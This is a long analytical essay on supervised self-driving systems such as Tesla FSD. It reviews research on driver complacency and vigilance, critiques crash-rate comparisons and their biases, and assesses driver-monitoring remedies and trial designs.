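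Catching errors that leave plenty of time to act is weak evidence that a driver would also catch one that leaves little time. Suppose a system makes 990 errors that leave the driver ten seconds to act and ten that leave two seconds. If drivers catch all of the first group and half of the second, they catch 99.5% of errors overall but miss five of those most likely to cause a serious crash.

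## How drivers' attention changes over months of use

A driver who catches nearly every error in the first week with a supervised driving system may catch fewer a year later, even if the errors leave just as much time to act. Three effects could cause this. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. Drivers also rely on the system more as it keeps succeeding, and may then check it too little, which is called *complacency*. Finally, when the system does the driving, drivers lose skill and become less aware of what is happening around the car.

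An investigator can look for each effect using different evidence. The vigilance decrement depends on how long the driver had been watching on the trip under investigation, complacency on how well the system had performed on earlier trips, and loss of skill on how little the driver had driven by hand.

### Long watches, growing reliance and fading skill

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured the vigilance decrement in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. They had to respond when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. They had no automation to trust, so complacency cannot explain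 the decline. But a road is much more varied than a blank dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to driving.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied complacency using a computer task that imitated part of a pilot's work. Participants did two jobs by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability was constant, but about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all the faults. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do, so it matters whether a driver is using a phone.

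Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is an argument about industrial control rooms, not an experiment. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses skill, and has to take over in unusual conditions, which need more skill than normal. The operator also needs time to work out the current state of the process, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. She argued that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

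There is less evidence that drivers lose skill. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), from DSHR's Blog, describes a hypothetical car that hands control to its owner once in 15,000 miles, so that the owner drives perhaps 50 times in a lifetime. This assumes that owners do no other driving, which isn't true of most today. There is better evidence that drivers lose track of the situation around them. The same post quotes press reports about Google employees who commuted in early self-driving prototypes. Cameras filmed some climbing into the back seat, and others dozed off. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's project, said it was hard for them to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

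### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has worked with MIT to film drivers during their first weeks with automation. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people from the Boston area, who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted how often drivers handled a phone, ate, used the car's screen or did anything else that took their eyes and hands away from driving. They analysed only driving on highway-type roads at speeds above 25 mph.

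The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on such activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B spent a smaller share of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist on than when they drove by hand, but by the second half of the month that share had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Volvo updated the software between groups, and the researchers changed the training. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it. Either change could have contributed to the difference,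 as could the longer distances that group C drove.

The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant. Group C's figures are firmer because they cover almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist use, but they show high distraction throughout and no clear growth. The study is fairly good evidence that people do more things other than driving when a Level 2 system is on, but weaker evidence about how quickly the habit develops.

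Some drivers may still work hard at supervising after weeks of use, at least on demanding roads. Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues, who took physiological measurements of drivers on the same roads before and after six weeks with partial automation. After six weeks, the drivers' mental workload was higher with the system on than when they drove by hand. Workload had fallen since the first test only on the simpler interstate.

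### The "six times as likely" figure

In his essay, Krikorian cited an unnamed IIHS study as finding that drivers became "more than six times as likely" to look at a phone after a month of using adaptive cruise control. The closest published match is in *Rinse and repeat*, which reported that when the ten drivers in group A used adaptive cruise control, their odds of manipulating a phone were 5.95 times higher in weeks 3 and 4 than in weeks 1 and 2. Adaptive cruise control does not steer, so it is much simpler than FSD.

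The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.75 to 20.3. Group A used adaptive cruise control on its own for 2.4 hours in the first half of the month and 0.9 hours in the second. Multiplying those hours by the share of time the drivers spent manipulating phones gives roughly 9 seconds of phone use in the first half and 36 seconds in the second. The average episode length suggests there were perhaps nine episodes in all.

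The same drivers' odds of manipulating a phone also rose about fourfold when they drove by hand. Even at the end of the month, the odds were no higher with adaptive cruise control than without it. With Pilot Assist, the estimated increase was 6.57-fold, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 1,065, so the data are compatible with almost any change.

Krikorian may instead have been thinking of an earlier result. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. They were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with the system on, and more so as they got used to it, but they did not text more often. IIHS later corrected coding errors in the Volvo data and withdrew the Evoque results from that analysis because they had not gone through the same checks.

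*Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) then reported on ten drivers, apparently the Evoque group. Both their overall distraction with electronics and their hands-off driving increased more with adaptive cruise control than without it, but their phone manipulation increased only when they drove without it.

The sixfold figure may therefore fairly describe how one small group changed over a month, but it is poor evidence that automation caused the change and no evidence about FSD. The correction notice has a similar problem. It says that Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In the 2024 analysis, the odds increased by a factor of 9.55 over the month, and the figure of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with driving by hand.

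### What Autopilot and FSD users do

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month, these drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot, which reminded them to turn the wheel slightly if it did not sense their hands. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated to louder warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

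The drivers had apparently learned how long they could wait before responding. In the periods around initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. The fall in escalated warnings is an improvement because it means fewer very long lapses, but short lapses became more frequent.

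The number of reminders is an imperfect measure of attention, because in about half the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but had not turned it enough for the sensor to detect. Behaviour also varied greatly between drivers. Autopilot shut off for the rest of the trip 16 times after a driver failed to respond, and 12 of those times involved the same driver.

Glance studies measure attention more directly. Daily Quiddity (2021) describes MIT research in which drivers looked away from the road for longer on average with Autopilot engaged than when driving by hand, and checked their mirrors and side windows less. But this comparison does not show whether the glances lengthened over months.

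Some owners come to treat these systems as if they needed no supervision. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey in which 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable doing so, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which may encourage this, but different cars also attract different buyers.

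Recent accounts from FSD users are consistent with this but less systematic. Mukherjee and colleagues summarise 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues conducted with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. Some users knowingly bypassed the hands-on-wheel check, and others used the system in unsafe situations because they did not understand its limits. The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, when the software made more errors.

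In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent* (2026), Fred Lambert describes using version 14, a much better release, every day for several weeks. He had tested every release for a decade and often corrected dangerous errors. With version 14 he could often drive hundreds of miles without intervening, and he noticed that he was becoming complacent. One person's impression cannot show how common this is, but Lambert had written about the risk for years, so ignorance of it does not explain his complacency.

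### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

The best-known contrary evidence is a 2019 MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. It concluded that the drivers in its sample kept their "functional vigilance", meaning they could detect important events and judge when to take over from the system. The researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, looking for "tricky situations" that might have led to a crash.

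*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, reports that the cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, and that the researchers identified 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of these situations and responded in good time in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell into an "other" category. There were no slow responses or missed detections.

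The researchers found the 8,682 situations by looking at disengagements, so the sample leaves out any event in which a driver failed to notice an error, left Autopilot on and got through without a crash. The study therefore shows that drivers who took over usually did so early, but not how often drivers failed to take over when they should have. By the rule of three, 8,682 independent situations without a miss would rule out a miss rate above about one in 2,900, but that limit doesn't apply to the events left out of the sample.

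The sample may also have been unusually careful. Edward Niedermeyer, a persistent critic of Tesla, explains in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that the wider MIT project recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums and word of mouth. People who borrowed MIT's own cars had to pass a driving-record check and received more training than ordinary buyers. All the drivers knew cameras were filming them. Niedermeyer suspects that Tesla enthusiasts would have been on their best behaviour, which is plausible but unproven.

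The study also does not rule out that drivers' attention declines as software improves and errors become rare. Its drivers encountered a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, so they had frequent practice. The MIT researchers suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep people vigilant, and acknowledged that problems could develop over longer periods. Elon Musk, who cited the study in Autopilot's defence, has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users and that the issue is "more one of complacency".

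Tesla's evidence for European regulators covers FSD itself and a far larger sample. Across 513 million lane changes in North America, the driver-monitoring system issued a warning in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5% of cases, and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla interprets this as high attentiveness, and it does suggest that drivers are rarely inattentive for long just before a lane change. However, the measure counts only lapses that the monitoring system detected, and BlueCruise's monitor classified both drivers in the fatal 2024 crashes as attentive.

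Lane changes are also an unusually favourable moment for driver attention, since the turn signal may prompt the driver to look up. The failures that most worry investigators often begin while the car is staying in its lane. The 2.5% is an average over all drivers, so to test for complacency Tesla would have to compare the same drivers in their first month and a year later.

Two other Tesla results have similar limits. In its European tests, drivers checked at least once before crossing the lane line in over 90% of cases, but these were engineering drivers, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla also recorded 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD than with manual driving. FSD may well make driving less tiring, or people may simply have used it more at hours when they were alert. Tesla could not adjust its fleet comparisons for the time of day.

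### When better software makes the combination worse

The safety of a supervised driving system depends on how often the software makes a dangerous error and on the share of those errors the driver misses. Multiplying the two gives the rate of uncaught errors. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Software | One error every | Share the driver misses | One uncaught error every |
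|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 miles |
| Better version, attentive driver | 10,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 100,000 miles |
| Better version, complacent driver | 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 50,000 miles |
| Much better version, no supervision | 100,000 miles | All | 100,000 miles |

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would see about 100 errors a year from the early version and one from the better version. If the share of errors that the driver misses rises from one in 1,000 to one in five, uncaught errors become twice as frequent, even though the software makes errors 100 times less often. The driver and software together become less safe than they were once the driver misses more than one error in ten, which is 100 times the original share.

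The harm from complacency is limited, because at worst the driver misses every error. In this example, once the software makes fewer than one error per 100,000 miles, the better car is safer than the early one even if nobody is watching. The danger lies between the early car's error rate and that threshold, where errors are too rare to keep the driver alert but still too common to ignore.

The conclusion depends heavily on how many errors drivers of the early version are assumed to miss. If they missed one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, an uncaught error would occur every 10,000 miles. The better version would then be five times safer, even with a driver who missed one in five. The MIT result suggests that drivers can be very good at catching frequent errors. The test-track experiments described earlier, in which 28% of drivers hit an object after half an hour of near-perfect automation,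 suggest that drivers could miss about one in five rare and sudden errors. But the MIT study and the test-track experiments covered different systems and situations, so combining their results would not give a reliable estimate for a real car.

The share of errors that drivers miss can also rise without any change in their attention. In the earlier example, a system makes 990 easy errors and ten hard ones, and drivers miss five of the hard ones. If an update removes the 990 easy errors, the share that drivers miss rises from 0.5% to 50%, but they still miss five. Anyone testing for complacency therefore has to compare how drivers handle the same kind of error.

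### The data that would settle it

To find out whether real systems behave like the example, researchers would need to count both the errors drivers caught and those they missed, for each software version and level of driver experience. They would have to find the missed errors by randomly reviewing ordinary drives, as described earlier.

The month-long studies were far too small to show whether experienced users miss more errors than new ones. If the software made one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, the 14 Autopilot drivers would have encountered about one in total. To reliably distinguish missing one error in ten from missing one in five, researchers would need about 200 errors from new users and 200 from experienced ones. At that error rate, this would take about 2 million miles of driving for each group. Tesla's customers covered that distance on FSD in about nine hours at the 2025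 rate, so the main difficulty is finding the errors in the recordings.

A controlled experiment would need far less driving. Researchers could recruit several hundred new owners and randomly assign them to come to a closed track after either a week or six months. Everyone would face the same staged failure only once, because people who have just seen one failure expect another. If the six-month group missed it more often, months of use would be the likely cause. Researchers could also stage the failure early in the drive for half of each group and after an hour for the rest, to measure how much of the decline in attention comes from supervising for a long time in one drive.

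## Comparing crash rates with and without the system

To judge whether a supervised driving system is safe enough, we need to compare how often drivers crash when using it with how often the same drivers would crash without it. A system can fail intermittently and still reduce crashes. Suppose drivers have ten crashes over a given distance without the system. The system prevents six of those by keeping a safe gap and holding the lane when the driver is drowsy, but its errors cause two new crashes, so the total falls from ten to six.

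That 40% reduction doesn't make the two new crashes acceptable if a repair could prevent them. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that a car with an acceptable overall crash rate can still need a recall for a specific dangerous behaviour. But finding the defect behind the two crashes doesn't prove that drivers would be safer with the system off. Tesla argues in its evidence for European regulators that FSD doesn't need flawless software to be safe, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring and education.

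### The manufacturers' case

Tesla's best evidence compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven by hand, rather than with the average American car. The hand-driven Teslas had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The evidence covers North American driving from January to October 2025 by customers whose cars have Hardware 4, the computer Tesla wants to use in Europe.

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A "minor" collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off such a restraint. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, and attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the preceding five seconds. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a several-month audit of the data.

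| Road type | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
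| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the reduction is statistically significant on all four road types. Minor collisions were also 48% to 59% less frequent with FSD. On urban collectors, FSD's major-collision rate fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. This is some evidence that the software improved, but FSD mileage also grew about 4.5-fold, and the new users may have driven differently from the old ones.

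A smaller data set comes from European customers. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that FSD cars in five countries had 12 crashes in 102.1 million kilometres between 10 April and 24 August 2026. Manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times as high. Reuters verified the counts. As zecar explains, in an earlier release of the European data Tesla counted both groups only from the date each country approved FSD, so they drove in the same countries and seasons.

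Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. That pressure is a reason to want a second independent review, but it is not evidence that the crash counts are wrong. An EU meeting expected to consider EU-wide approval is now due on 15 December 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

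Koopman cites GM's claim that Super Cruise has had zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. This record is not comparable with Tesla's, because Tesla also counts crashes that were somebody else's fault.

### The effect of road type

Drivers use these systems more on highways, where crashes are rarer, which can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose crashes occur once per 4 million miles on highways and once per 1 million miles in cities, whether or not the system is on. Suppose also that 80% of the miles driven with the system are on highways, compared with 40% of the miles driven by hand. There would then be 0.4 crashes per million miles with the system and 0.7 without it, even though the system has no effect on crashes.

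| | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Driving by hand | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.7 |

The system appears about 43% safer (0.4 compared with 0.7), even though it makes no difference on either kind of road. The assumed gap in crash rates between the roads is realistic. In *Convenience or safety system?*, a 2024 study for IIHS, Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. The crash rate on all other roads was about three times as high.

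In Tesla's North American data, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. To correct for this, we can apply the manual crash rate on each type of road to the miles that FSD drove there. Manual driving would then have produced about 752 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382. This correction lowers the estimated reduction in major collisions from 61% to 49%.

The same correction lowers the European ratio from 4.1 to about 3.4. With only 12 FSD crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1.9 to 6.5. The European data also cover less than five months, including the summer, so they can't show how FSD performs in winter or after a year of use, when drivers may have grown complacent.

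Separating four types of road is a strength of Tesla's analysis, but each type still includes easy and difficult driving. Manually driven Teslas had 45% fewer major collisions per mile on European highways than on North American ones. That difference, in which FSD played no part, is as large as the difference between FSD and manual driving on North American highways. Traffic, speed limits and driving habits can evidently affect collision rates a great deal within a single road type.

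### Different cars, drivers and weather

Vehicle age matters most in Tesla's public safety report, which compares FSD with a "U.S. average". The average American car is over 12 years old and often lacks emergency braking. In the November 2025 edition, FSD had one major highway collision per 8.9 million miles, against a US average of one per 1.5 million, which makes FSD look 5.9 times safer. But Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one per 5 million, so much of the apparent benefit would remain with FSD switched off. Koopman therefore estimates that FSD itself could have contributed at most a factor of 1.8 to the difference.

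That comparison also makes Teslas look better because it counts more types of crash for other cars. To estimate the US average, Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes recorded by CISS, a federal sampling programme. Koopman explains that this baseline includes vehicles that needed towing but whose airbags did not deploy, while Tesla's count of its own major collisions excludes such crashes.

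Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters asked to review Tesla's method considered the statistics misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises the finding as a threefold exaggeration. Senator Markey's office noted in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that Tesla has also advertised "85% less crashes" under a revised method. These criticisms are persuasive against the comparison with the average car but much weaker against the comparison with other Teslas.

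Even among Tesla owners, people who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than the others, and may live where the roads are better. The manual group includes people who never use FSD and people who use it for part of their driving.

Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. If they take over in heavy rain, more of the dangerous miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently separate its fleet data by weather, lighting, time of day or traffic density, and that its results therefore show associations and do not prove cause. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if tired or drunk drivers turn FSD on because they don't trust themselves to drive, which would make its miles riskier than average.

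### Crashes that follow a takeover

Suppose FSD approaches roadworks in the wrong lane. The driver takes over, tries to merge and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Under Tesla's five-second rule, this counts as a manual crash. Counting it as manual instead of FSD noticeably lowers FSD's crash rate but hardly changes the manual rate, because the manual group has 33 times as many major collisions.

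Koopman argues that Tesla should use 30 seconds, as NHTSA's reporting order does. A longer window would include more crashes that FSD helped to cause, but also some that FSD did not, such as when a driver turns it off at the entrance to a car park and hits a post 25 seconds later. Tesla could publish the count for several windows, which would show whether the choice matters.

The five-second rule alone probably doesn't explain Tesla's result. With road types held equal, the rule would have to leave out about 350 major collisions to account for the whole difference, nearly as many as the 382 Tesla attributed to FSD. Successful takeovers don't bias this comparison. When a driver prevents a crash that the software would have caused, the driver and system together have avoided it, so the comparison should credit them jointly.

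Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it never received data because the car was too badly damaged. Missing crashes make Teslas look better against the national average. They would distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Teslas only if they were more common in one group than in the other.

Several modest biases could still add up. The next table starts with Tesla's North American data and applies several adjustments. The last three are assumptions, chosen to show how large the combined effect could be.

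| Adjustment, added to those above it | Major collisions expected from manual driving | FSD major collisions | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 969 | 382 | 61% |
| Same mix of road types | 752 | 382 | 49% |
| Crashes are three times as frequent in bad conditions, which make up 20% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles | 591 | 382 | 35% |
| FSD users would crash 20% less than other owners anyway | 473 | 382 | 19% |
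| Tesla's count leaves out 90 FSD crashes | 473 | 472 | None |

The apparent benefit disappears only if all of these biases act in the same direction. A real benefit is therefore plausible, perhaps likely, but its size is very uncertain. It could be larger than 49% if FSD users tend to turn the system on when they are tired.

### What insurance and police data show

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), avoid some of these problems by comparing cars that have a system with similar cars that don't. They count every relevant crash, whether or not the system was on, so they don't need a five-second rule. Turning the system off before a difficult stretch of road doesn't make it look safer, because a crash there still counts.

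In 2021, HLDI studied insurance claims for damage that drivers caused to other people's property. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer such claims than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or the Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer claims than those without, and BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, did not reduce claims further.

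A hidden difference between cars may explain the larger BMW reduction. Cicchino later found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at higher speeds. Cruise control itself may therefore have had no effect.

Claims data include many crashes in places where drivers seldom use these systems, so Cicchino looked at police reports of rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads. Driving Assistant Plus was not associated with significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than lane-departure prevention alone. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes of both types, but they also had fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference.

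This low-speed check can reveal a bias that researchers haven't measured. Tesla could run a similar check by comparing the crash rates of FSD users and other owners when both groups drive by hand. If the FSD users still crash less often, they are probably safer drivers or drive in safer places.

Cicchino also cites two studies by other researchers. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Goodall adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the system's greater use on freeways and found that the crash rates with and without it were closer than Tesla had reported.

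IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable summary of the evidence on the BMWs and Nissans studied, but it goes too far if applied to FSD. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and had much simpler systems. The researchers also didn't know how often drivers used the systems. If a system halves the crash rate while it is on, but drivers use it for only 30% of their highway miles, highway crashes fall by just 15%, which can easily go undetected.

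HLDI has since published a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that the benefits of emergency braking, lane-departure prevention and high-beam assist increase as carmakers combine and improve them. This strengthens the case for crash-avoidance features, which work while a person drives, but it doesn't show that a system that takes over steering and speed adds any further benefit.

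### Disputes over the federal crash filings

Critics of Tesla's figures have used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. From these reports, Motorhead, a pseudonymous commentator, counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Off-highway crashes had risen by 186% in a year and highway crashes by 160%. Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe than human drivers.

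The counts can't support that conclusion because mileage also grew quickly. The percentages imply about 350 such crashes in the same months of 2025, so the total rose 2.7-fold. In those months of 2025, North American cars with Hardware 4 covered about 6 million miles a day on FSD. By early 2026, owners were averaging over 20 million a day, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The second figure probably covers more cars, so mileage may have grown less than threefold, but that growth could still explain most or all of the increase in crashes.

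Tesla's 2025 crash rates suggest that the shift towards city driving described earlier would by itself raise the overall rate by about 7%. The crash counts companies file also combine FSD with Autopilot and follow a 30-second rule, so dividing them by FSD mileage wouldn't give a fair rate.

Tesla reports 322 major FSD collisions in North America from January to September 2025, on Hardware 4 alone. The federal total for 2025 is roughly 350 reports, but it should be much higher than Tesla's count because it should also include Autopilot, FSD on older computers and crashes up to 30 seconds after a takeover. Late or missing reports may partly explain the small gap, as may Tesla's definition of "major", which includes some crashes without an airbag deployment. An auditor would have to match the two lists crash by crash to determine the cause.

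*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. If owners were still driving 20 million miles a day on FSD, they drove about 620 million miles that month. At the national average rate, that distance would produce about seven fatal crashes. The national average is too lenient a standard for newer cars driven mostly on highways, but the record number of crashes is not evidence that the crash rate was also a record.

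*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths identified from the filings. Because of Tesla's redactions, outsiders often can't tell which system was on or what it did. Reports like this are useful for finding crashes that deserve investigation, but they can't show whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

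The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. Tesla could invite owners who want FSD but don't have it, give half of them a free subscription chosen by lottery, and ask the rest to wait a year. Researchers would count every crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. The lottery would make the groups alike in age, skill, roads and weather, apart from chance differences. Counting every crash would also avoid the argument over whether to blame FSD for crashes that follow a takeover, since a crash eight seconds after one would be included in the FSD group's total.

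Such a trial is feasible. Suppose owners drive 10,000 miles a year, use FSD for 40% of that distance and have 49% fewer major collisions while using it. Their total number of major collisions would fall by about 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need roughly 70,000 owners in each group for a year, about as many people as were using FSD in Europe by September 2026. Also counting minor collisions would reduce this to about 17,000 in each group, if FSD reduces them by a similar proportion. Neither version would be large enough to measure the effect on deaths reliably.

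The trial would need an agreed definition of a crash and a complete list of crashes, checked against police and insurance records so that crashes that destroy a car's transmitter are still counted. Researchers outside the company should hold the data and publish their method before they see the results. They should also record the software version and each owner's months of experience, because an average over the year could hide the effect of a bad update or a gradual decline in owners' attention.

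If Tesla won't run a trial, the next best design compares the same driver on the same stretch of road, at a similar hour and in similar weather, with FSD on and off. Researchers would need the location and time of every trip, including uneventful ones, and the time of every takeover. They could add weather and traffic from public records. They would still have to account for why the driver used FSD on one day and not another. Fatigue could be one reason, and public records don't show it.

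## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A remedy works only if it acts on the cause of the failure. Suppose a car with a supervised driving system engaged hits a stopped vehicle in low sun. Stricter attention monitoring might have prevented the crash if the driver was reading a message, but probably not if he was watching the road and expected the car to brake. An earlier warning would have helped only if the software could detect that its cameras had lost the view. Blocking the system in low sun would have left the driver in full control, but low sun dazzles people too, so he might have crashed anyway.

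### Monitoring hands and eyes

Torque sensors in the steering column measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. They are cheap and work in the dark, but a driver can satisfy them by keeping one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight on it. They also miss a light grip, as they often did in the month-long Autopilot study.

Camera-based monitoring estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. It can detect someone who is holding the wheel but looking down at a phone, which a torque sensor cannot. It works poorly when sunglasses, darkness or a covered lens hides the eyes.

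How well a warning works also depends on how the software counts glances. In the San Antonio crash, each brief glance at the road restarted BlueCruise's five-second timer. A driver who looks away for 4.8 seconds, glances up for 0.2 and repeats this will never set off such a timer, although he sees the road for only 2.4 seconds a minute. A rule that required five seconds of looking ahead in every ten would warn him early in his second look away. It would also warn a careful driver who checks the mirrors and side windows at a busy merge, unless the software counted those checks as part of driving.

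Neither kind of sensor can measure whether the driver understands what is about to happen. Some drivers in the test-track experiments hit an object they were looking at because they expected the car to avoid it. Gaze monitoring can reduce inattention but has little effect on the mistaken expectation that the car will respond. Tesla warns in its manual that its monitoring may miss an inattentive driver, and that "the absence of a warning does not mean it is safe" to stop supervising.

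IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". The acceptable system was Teammate on the Lexus LS. According to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*, it scored "good" in four of seven categories, including attention reminders, but only "marginal" for driver monitoring. The two marginal systems were GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot and FSD Beta each scored poorly in five categories. The system on the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio crash, was also rated poor, according to Autobody News' *IIHS ratings expose driving automation flaws*.

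In PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey points out that in each category, at least one system performed well, so the fixes already existed and some might need only a software update. But the ratings assess the design of the safeguards and do not measure crashes, and they apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested. For Tesla that was version 2023.7.10, which is too old to be good evidence about FSD in late 2026.

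Trials of attention reminders have given mixed results. Reminders did not prevent the test-track crashes, and drivers in the Autopilot study learned how long they could ignore them. A lockout is harder to exploit because the driver loses the feature for the rest of the trip or longer. However, one driver accounted for most of the lockouts in the Autopilot study, so lockouts may deal with a few persistent offenders but do little about everyone else's short lapses.

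### What monitoring has allowed since 2025

Tesla has been relaxing its monitoring as FSD improves. In August 2025, the company and its representatives said that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that there would be fewer reminders, which drivers call "nags". Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, quoted these statements in a letter to Tesla and asked about a function that encouraged drivers to turn on FSD when they appeared drowsy. She was concerned that it encouraged the people least able to supervise the system to use it. A drowsy driver who refuses to stop may be safer if the car is holding the lane, but he is also less likely to catch its errors, and the offer may persuade him to keep driving.

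In December 2025, Elon Musk said that FSD version 14.2.1 allowed drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving was still illegal in nearly every American state.

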